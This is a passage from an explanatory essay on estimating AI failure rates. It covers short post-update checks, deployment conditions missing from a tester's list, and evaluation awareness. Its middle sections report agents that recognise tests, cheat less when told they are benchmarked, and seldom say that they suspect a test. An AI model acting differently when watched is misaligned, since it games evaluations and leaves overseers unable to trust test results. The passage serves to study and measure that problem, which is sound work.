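A short check after an update can't establish that nothing has changed. If the clear-day failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, the overall rate in the original city rises from 6.1% to 8.9%. Yet 20 clear-day trials of the new version would produce no failures 36% of the time.

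The estimate can also be wrong because deployment includes conditions missing from the tester's list. If 3% of trips are in unlisted conditions, the average failure rate could be anywhere from 5.9% to 8.9%, even if the estimates for the listed conditions are exact. The tester can put an upper limit on the unlisted share by checking deployment records. If 1,000 randomly chosen trips all fit the list, unlisted conditions probably make up less than 0.3% of deployment, provided the tester would recognise an unlisted condition.

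### When the policy recognises a test

A language-model agent may behave differently in testing than in deployment because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internals linked awareness of being tested to the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on one task, in which telling Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark cut the share of runs in which it cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

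If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more trials won't remove the bias. Suppose an agent cheats in 34% of ordinary runs but in only 7% of tests, and recognises every test. After 100 trials, the estimate is about 7%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. After 10,000 trials, the standard error is 0.26 points, but the estimate is still about 27 points below the rate in ordinary runs. Reweighting the trials doesn't help either, because they include none in which the agent failed to recognise the test.

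The tester can vary the clues that reveal a test and measure how behaviour changes, as peralice did, but this measures only the effect of those clues. The agent may suspect a test even without them. Discarding the trials in which an agent mentions being tested is also unreliable, because an agent can recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

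A more direct remedy is to review a random sample of ordinary deployment sessions. If the agent can't tell which sessions will be reviewed, and reviewers can recognise failures, the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use. But that estimate is available only after deployment begins, when failures affect real users.
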